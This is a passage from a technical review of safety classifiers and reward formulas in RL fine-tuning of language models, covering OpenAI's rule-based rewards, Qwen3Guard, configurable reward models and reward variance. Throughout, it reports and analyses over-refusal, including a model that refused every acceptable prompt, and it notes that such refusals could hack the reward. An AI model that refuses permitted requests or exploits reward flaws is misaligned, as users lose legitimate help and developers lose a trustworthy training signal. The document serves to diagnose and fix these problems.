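A modified version of GRPO raised helpfulness on the harmless prompts further. GRPO normally maximises the average reward, but this version gives extra weight to the worst answers in each group. If most answers to a harmless prompt are good and one is a refusal with a reward near zero, training lowers the probability of that refusal especially strongly. The models trained this way earned higher rewards on harmless prompts than those trained with ordinary GRPO, and their safety rewards were only negligibly lower.

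The weakness of separate rewards is that they depend on correct prompt labels. If an acceptable prompt is labeled "harmful", only the harm score counts, so a refusal is the safest response. If a harmful prompt is labeled "harmless", the model earns reward for complying and no classifier checks the result. OpenAI's automatic and human labels disagree often enough that these errors matter.

Even with correct labels, a model that learns to refuse some prompts can start refusing others. Lee and colleagues also used separate rewards, and their Qwen model still became more prone to over-refusal.

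### Fitted and fixed weights

Mu and colleagues varied only the weights in a hybrid reward, using the same Large grader and training the same Medium model each time. They set the weights by hand instead of fitting them, with 1 for an ideal answer, ⅓ for an acceptable one with flaws in style, −⅓ for an undesired or illogical one, and −1 for disallowed content. They tested these weights both unscaled and multiplied by ten.

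| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Acceptable prompts refused | Ideal style on hard-refusal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 6.3% | 76.7% |
| Fixed weights | 96.2% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| Fixed weights × 10 | 98.6% | 12.3% | 67.5% |
| Fitted weights, no helpfulness model on safety prompts | 94.1% | 8.7% | 74.4% |

As with the grader experiment, this report swaps the paper's headings for safety and over-refusal in these figures. The swap fits the paper's text, which reports that fixed weights generally led to more over-refusal and could make the model safer. The rows for a reward model trained on outdated safety data need no swap, because they agree with the text as printed.

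Moving from fitted weights to the large fixed ones reduced unsafe answers by 4.1 points but almost doubled over-refusal. Over-refusal rose this much even though the grader used 200 times the trained model's compute. The difference may arise because fitting accounts for the scale of the helpfulness scores and the type of prompt, whereas the fixed weights do not. A developer who cares mainly about safety might still prefer the fixed weights.

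The last row of the table shows a run in which the rules alone supplied the reward on safety prompts. Over-refusal was 2.4 points higher than with the full hybrid reward, and safety was about the same. The over-refusal gap is small enough to be chance and far smaller than the one in the Qwen experiment, probably because OpenAI's rules themselves reward complete answers to acceptable prompts.

A good formula can also partly correct a bad helpfulness model. OpenAI's Medium model refused 24.7% of acceptable prompts when trained with a reward model that had learned from human safety data. Adding the rule-based reward lowered this to 8.3%, but the share of answers without disallowed content also fell, from 99.3% to 96.2%.

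How well fitted weights work depends on the examples used to fit them. Mu and colleagues fitted theirs to synthetic answers before reinforcement learning began, so the weights don't adapt when the trained model starts to write answers that the grader grades incorrectly.

### Errors that no formula can correct

All these formulas move the balance between refusing and answering, but none of them helps the classifier tell harmful answers from acceptable ones. Suppose a formula gives an answer the reward $a$ if the classifier passes it and $b$ if the classifier flags it. Answering an acceptable prompt earns $a - (a-b)f$ on average, and answering a harmful one earns $a - (a-b)t$. The difference is

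$$(a - b)(t - f) = (a - b) \times J.$$

A larger penalty widens the difference, and the reward for refusing can then be set to a value within it. If J is 0, there is no difference, so no such value exists. A formula can still discard information that the classifier provides, as Lee and colleagues found when they reduced a probability to a yes or no. Ball and Haupt's reward for distance from the threshold is meant to use more of that information by steering the model away from answers that the classifier is unsure about.

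A classifier can also be useless on some topics even when its average J is well above 0. In the earlier case where the weak classifier's false alarms all fall on 30% of acceptable topics, the Qwen hybrid reward with a helpfulness score of 0 gives −10 for answering on those topics and −5 for refusing, so the model learns to refuse. For answering to earn more than refusing, the developer would have to lower the reward for refusing below −10. But answering a harmful prompt earns −7.5 on average, so the model would then answer harmful prompts too.

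Separate rewards avoid this problem because the prompt labels add information that the classifier's outputs lack. However, if the developer produces the labels with the same classifier, the labels may well contain the same mistakes, and the model being trained will still learn to refuse those topics.

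## Weaknesses that a larger classifier does not cure

When a safety classifier makes errors that no reward formula can correct, its developer may replace it with a larger one. This helps if the original was too small to tell harmful answers from acceptable ones. But a classifier of any size can give a poor training signal if its training data are unbalanced, if its content policy differs from the developer's, or if it gives nearly the same score to every answer the model being trained is likely to write.

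### A reward model that taught total refusal

In OpenAI's first attempt to train with human safety data, the model refused every acceptable prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Experienced annotators collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. Their instructions were to collect diverse answers but didn't specify how often the answers to an acceptable prompt should include a refusal, and only a third of those prompts got one. The training set had 2,679 acceptable prompts and the same number that called for a hard refusal. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones.

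For most acceptable prompts, then, the reward model's training data included no comparison in which a helpful answer beat a refusal. If refusals won three comparisons for every one they lost, a model whose scores depended only on whether an answer was a refusal would fit the data best by scoring refusals $\ln 3$, or about 1.1 points, above other answers on every prompt. The real reward model did better, probably because safety data made up only 1% of its training set and the rest trained it on helpfulness. But it still gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers on acceptable prompts.

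Mu and colleagues say the near-equal scores made the reward easier to hack. Some refusals probably scored higher than a typical answer, and training would have reinforced those refusals. The model was also learning to refuse harmful prompts, and the reward did little to stop it from extending those refusals to acceptable prompts.

Lack of capacity probably doesn't explain this weakness. The main experiments used Large reward models, and this one was presumably Large too. A larger model trained on the same comparisons would have had the same gap in its data.

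To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the flawed answers to each acceptable prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50. The next model, the one in OpenAI's three-way comparison, no longer refused everything but still refused about 15% of acceptable prompts. The list may not have covered enough of the ways a model can decline a request.

Guard models are also sensitive to the balance of safe and unsafe examples in their training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, from 1:1, made the guard model pass some borderline texts it had previously flagged. A developer comparing two guard models could mistake such a shift for a difference in ability.

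### Accurate by the wrong rules

A guard model can apply its own content policy correctly and still misclassify text under the developer's policy. The Qwen team addressed this by adding the "controversial" label. They trained stricter and looser models on one half of the data, used them to label the other half, and marked a text as controversial when the two gave different labels. The finished guard model has a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe.

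The table shows F1 scores on three sets of prompts for a 4-billion-parameter version, before the team used a larger model to clean up the training labels.

| Benchmark | No controversial label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |

The same model gains or loses 12 to 16 points when switched between strict and loose mode, because ToxicChat and OpenAI's set have more permissive labels than Aegis. Model size matters much less here. In the final versions, the 0.6-billion-parameter model scores 77.7 on ToxicChat in loose mode, while the 8-billion-parameter model scores 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, the small model scores 90.8 in strict mode, while the large one scores 76.0 in loose mode.

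WildGuard has no such setting. It scores 89.4 on Aegis but 72.1 on OpenAI's moderation set, where the Qwen team found it overly conservative. A developer with a policy like OpenAI's would see many false alarms from WildGuard on the same kinds of content throughout training.

These figures are for prompts, but a reward usually depends on how the classifier labels answers, where the mode matters less. The two modes differ by about two points or less on five of the seven answer benchmarks, and by 6.8 points at most. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmarks label risky prompts as unsafe, while others label them as safe on the assumption that the answer will be safe. But a disagreement over a single category could still teach the trained model to refuse that whole category while barely affecting the average F1 score.

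A mismatch can also make a classifier miss violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Llama Guard often passed insults and profanity that the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, explicitly defines as rude. Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that check images. Many could recognise risky content but didn't consistently change their decision when a different policy applied to the same image.

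### A reward model that reads the content policy

One remedy is to put the policy in the classifier's input and train the classifier to follow it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model takes a conversation and a written policy as input and scores the last answer for safety.

The researchers reused existing conversations and changed the policies. For each conversation, another model invented one category of harm that the answer would violate and one that it wouldn't. Adding the first to the policy changed a safe answer's correct label to unsafe. They also wrote stricter and looser versions of the same rule to teach the model how severe a violation was. They kept a pair only if they could be confident that the stricter version caught at least 95% of what the looser one caught.

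The model was then tested on CoSApien, a benchmark of 200 prompts with unusual policies. One policy, for a game developer, permits graphic fights but not severed limbs. Calibration error measures how far the scores are from the true probability of harm, and 0 is perfect.

| Classifier | Parameters | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurable reward model | 8 billion | 94.6 | 0.076 |
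| Same, without the invented categories | 8 billion | 81.5 | 0.123 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 84.0 | 0.169 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 86.9 | 0.156 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 85.9 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 30 billion | 82.2 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1, with reasoning | 70 billion | 82.7 | 0.249 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they differ only in training data. Training on the invented categories raised F1 by 13 points, while judges up to nine times larger did worse than the configurable model. Its lead was smaller or absent on more familiar policies. The configurable model had learned from BeaverTails training data, but the 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge still had a higher F1 on that benchmark (93.1 against 91.1), although the configurable model was much better calibrated.

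It also did best on two over-refusal benchmarks, with an F1 of 94.1 on XSTest and 83.1 on OR-Bench. Llama Guard 3 scored 83.6 and 78.4, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 91.8 and 46.9. These scores reflect the classifiers' errors, not refusals by a trained model. The researchers put "Sure." in front of each prompt to make it look like an answer, then checked whether the classifier flagged it correctly.

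They tested the effect on training separately, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for each of five policies. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. Averaged over the five policies, the results with their online reinforcement learning method were:

| Source of the safety score (all 8 billion parameters) | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 |
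| Llama 3.1, as a general grader | 0.90 | 3.61 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 |

Capacity can't explain these differences, since all three classifiers are the same size. Training with the configurable model gave better results than Llama Guard on both measures. Compared with the general grader, it gave a more helpful but less safe model, which could be a different point on the same trade-off curve. Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on safety for one policy, an Arab publisher's, and found that the configurable model gave the better trade-off throughout. The averages for Llama Guard are slightly uncertain, because the paper prints identical results for two of the policies and one set may be a copying error.

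The configurable model doesn't always follow the written policy. Under a strict policy, it flagged 84.3% of answers that violated a given category. When the researchers deleted the category from the policy, it still flagged about 72%. When they replaced the category with a rule that explicitly allowed the content, the rate fell to about 14%. A developer who uses such a model should therefore state what is allowed as well as what is forbidden. The researchers didn't test whether longer training would exploit the model's errors.

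### Scores with too little spread

A classifier can follow the right policy, rank every answer correctly and still be a slow teacher. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the answers that the trained model is likely to give to a prompt:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{average of } (r - \bar{r})^2,$$

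where $\bar{r}$ is the average score. Suppose the trained model gives four answers equally often, and A is the best and D the worst.

| Classifier | A | B | C | D | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 6 of 6 | 0.00025 |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 5 of 6 | 0.125 |

The second classifier makes an error, but the variance of its scores is 500 times higher. Training shifts probability towards answers that score above average, so each update changes very little when the scores are close together. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. That minimum time is therefore about eight times longer for the first classifier.

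Multiplying the scores by a constant would widen the gaps between them, but it would also magnify noise. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the spread of a group's scores. If a trivial change in wording moves the first classifier's score by 0.03, that is enough to put B below C. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling up the rewards didn't change the pattern of results.

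The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on general instructions, with an existing reward model standing in for true human preferences. The researchers built five ordinary reward models from the same starting model, varying how many of the training comparisons used Pythia's own answers instead of answers from other models. They also tested the true reward itself and a compressed version that ranked every answer the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. The table leaves out two of the five ordinary models, those with Pythia's own answers in 75% and 25% of their training comparisons.

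| Reward | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% Pythia answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models. Early in training, an ordinary reward model could outperform the true reward. After one pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which had an artificially low variance, so the exact values mean little.

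Accuracy still matters, especially in long runs. With the ordinary reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. In a second experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models had the highest variance for every trained model. The score it gave rose the most during training, but true quality didn't rise to match. The reward model that produced the best results also differed between trained models, so a benchmark can't identify the best one for every case.

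Razin and colleagues tested this on general instructions, not safety, and the models they trained had at most about 3 billion parameters. The theory applies to any reward, though, and guard models may be particularly prone to the problem. Jiang and colleagues note that classifiers trained to give a label tend to produce probabilities close to 0 or 1, so two answers on the same side of the threshold get nearly the same score. If a larger guard model is more confident, its scores could be even less spread out.

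Training the classifier on answers from the model being trained seems the most promising remedy. In the Pythia experiment, this doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on those answers without changing the reward model's size. However, accuracy on other models' answers fell, so a developer who chose by an ordinary benchmark would have picked the reward model with the lowest variance of the five. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) instead proposes adjusting the rewards during GRPO, and proves that this can increase the variance for the starting model. The adjustment changes how the algorithm uses the scores but can't add information that the classifier lacks.

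### Finding the cause before enlarging the classifier

A developer can check for these problems with a few hundred of the trained model's answers, labelled by people who know the content policy. The sample should include both refusals and good answers to the same acceptable prompts.

If refusals score about as well as good answers on acceptable prompts, the training data may be unbalanced. Counting how often refusals are preferred and rejected in those data will help confirm this. Mu and colleagues recommend checking how a reward ranks held-out answers before any reinforcement learning, because problems with human data often become apparent only after training ends. Such a check would probably have caught the fault in their case, if the held-out answers had included enough refusals of acceptable prompts.

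When a classifier's content policy differs from the developer's, its errors are concentrated in a few categories. The developer can test for this by relabeling those answers according to the classifier's published policy. If most of the errors disappear, the classifier is working as designed and needs a different setting, new labels or a different written policy.

The developer can check the spread by sampling 8 or 16 answers to each prompt and calculating the variance of their scores. Low variance is a problem only if people see real differences between the answers. If the answers are all equally good, the classifier is right to score them alike, and the model can learn little from the prompt. The Qwen team left out prompts with uniform verdicts for this reason.

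The errors that remain are better candidates for a larger classifier. The developer can test this with little compute by scoring the same labelled answers with a larger model from the same family, trained on the same data and with its threshold set to catch the same share of harmful answers. Fewer false alarms, particularly on technical subjects or in less common languages, would suggest that the smaller classifier lacked capacity. If the larger model makes the same errors, better labels are likely to help more than further size. Repeating the test on answers from partway through a training run is useful because the classifier's error rates change as the model being trained changes.
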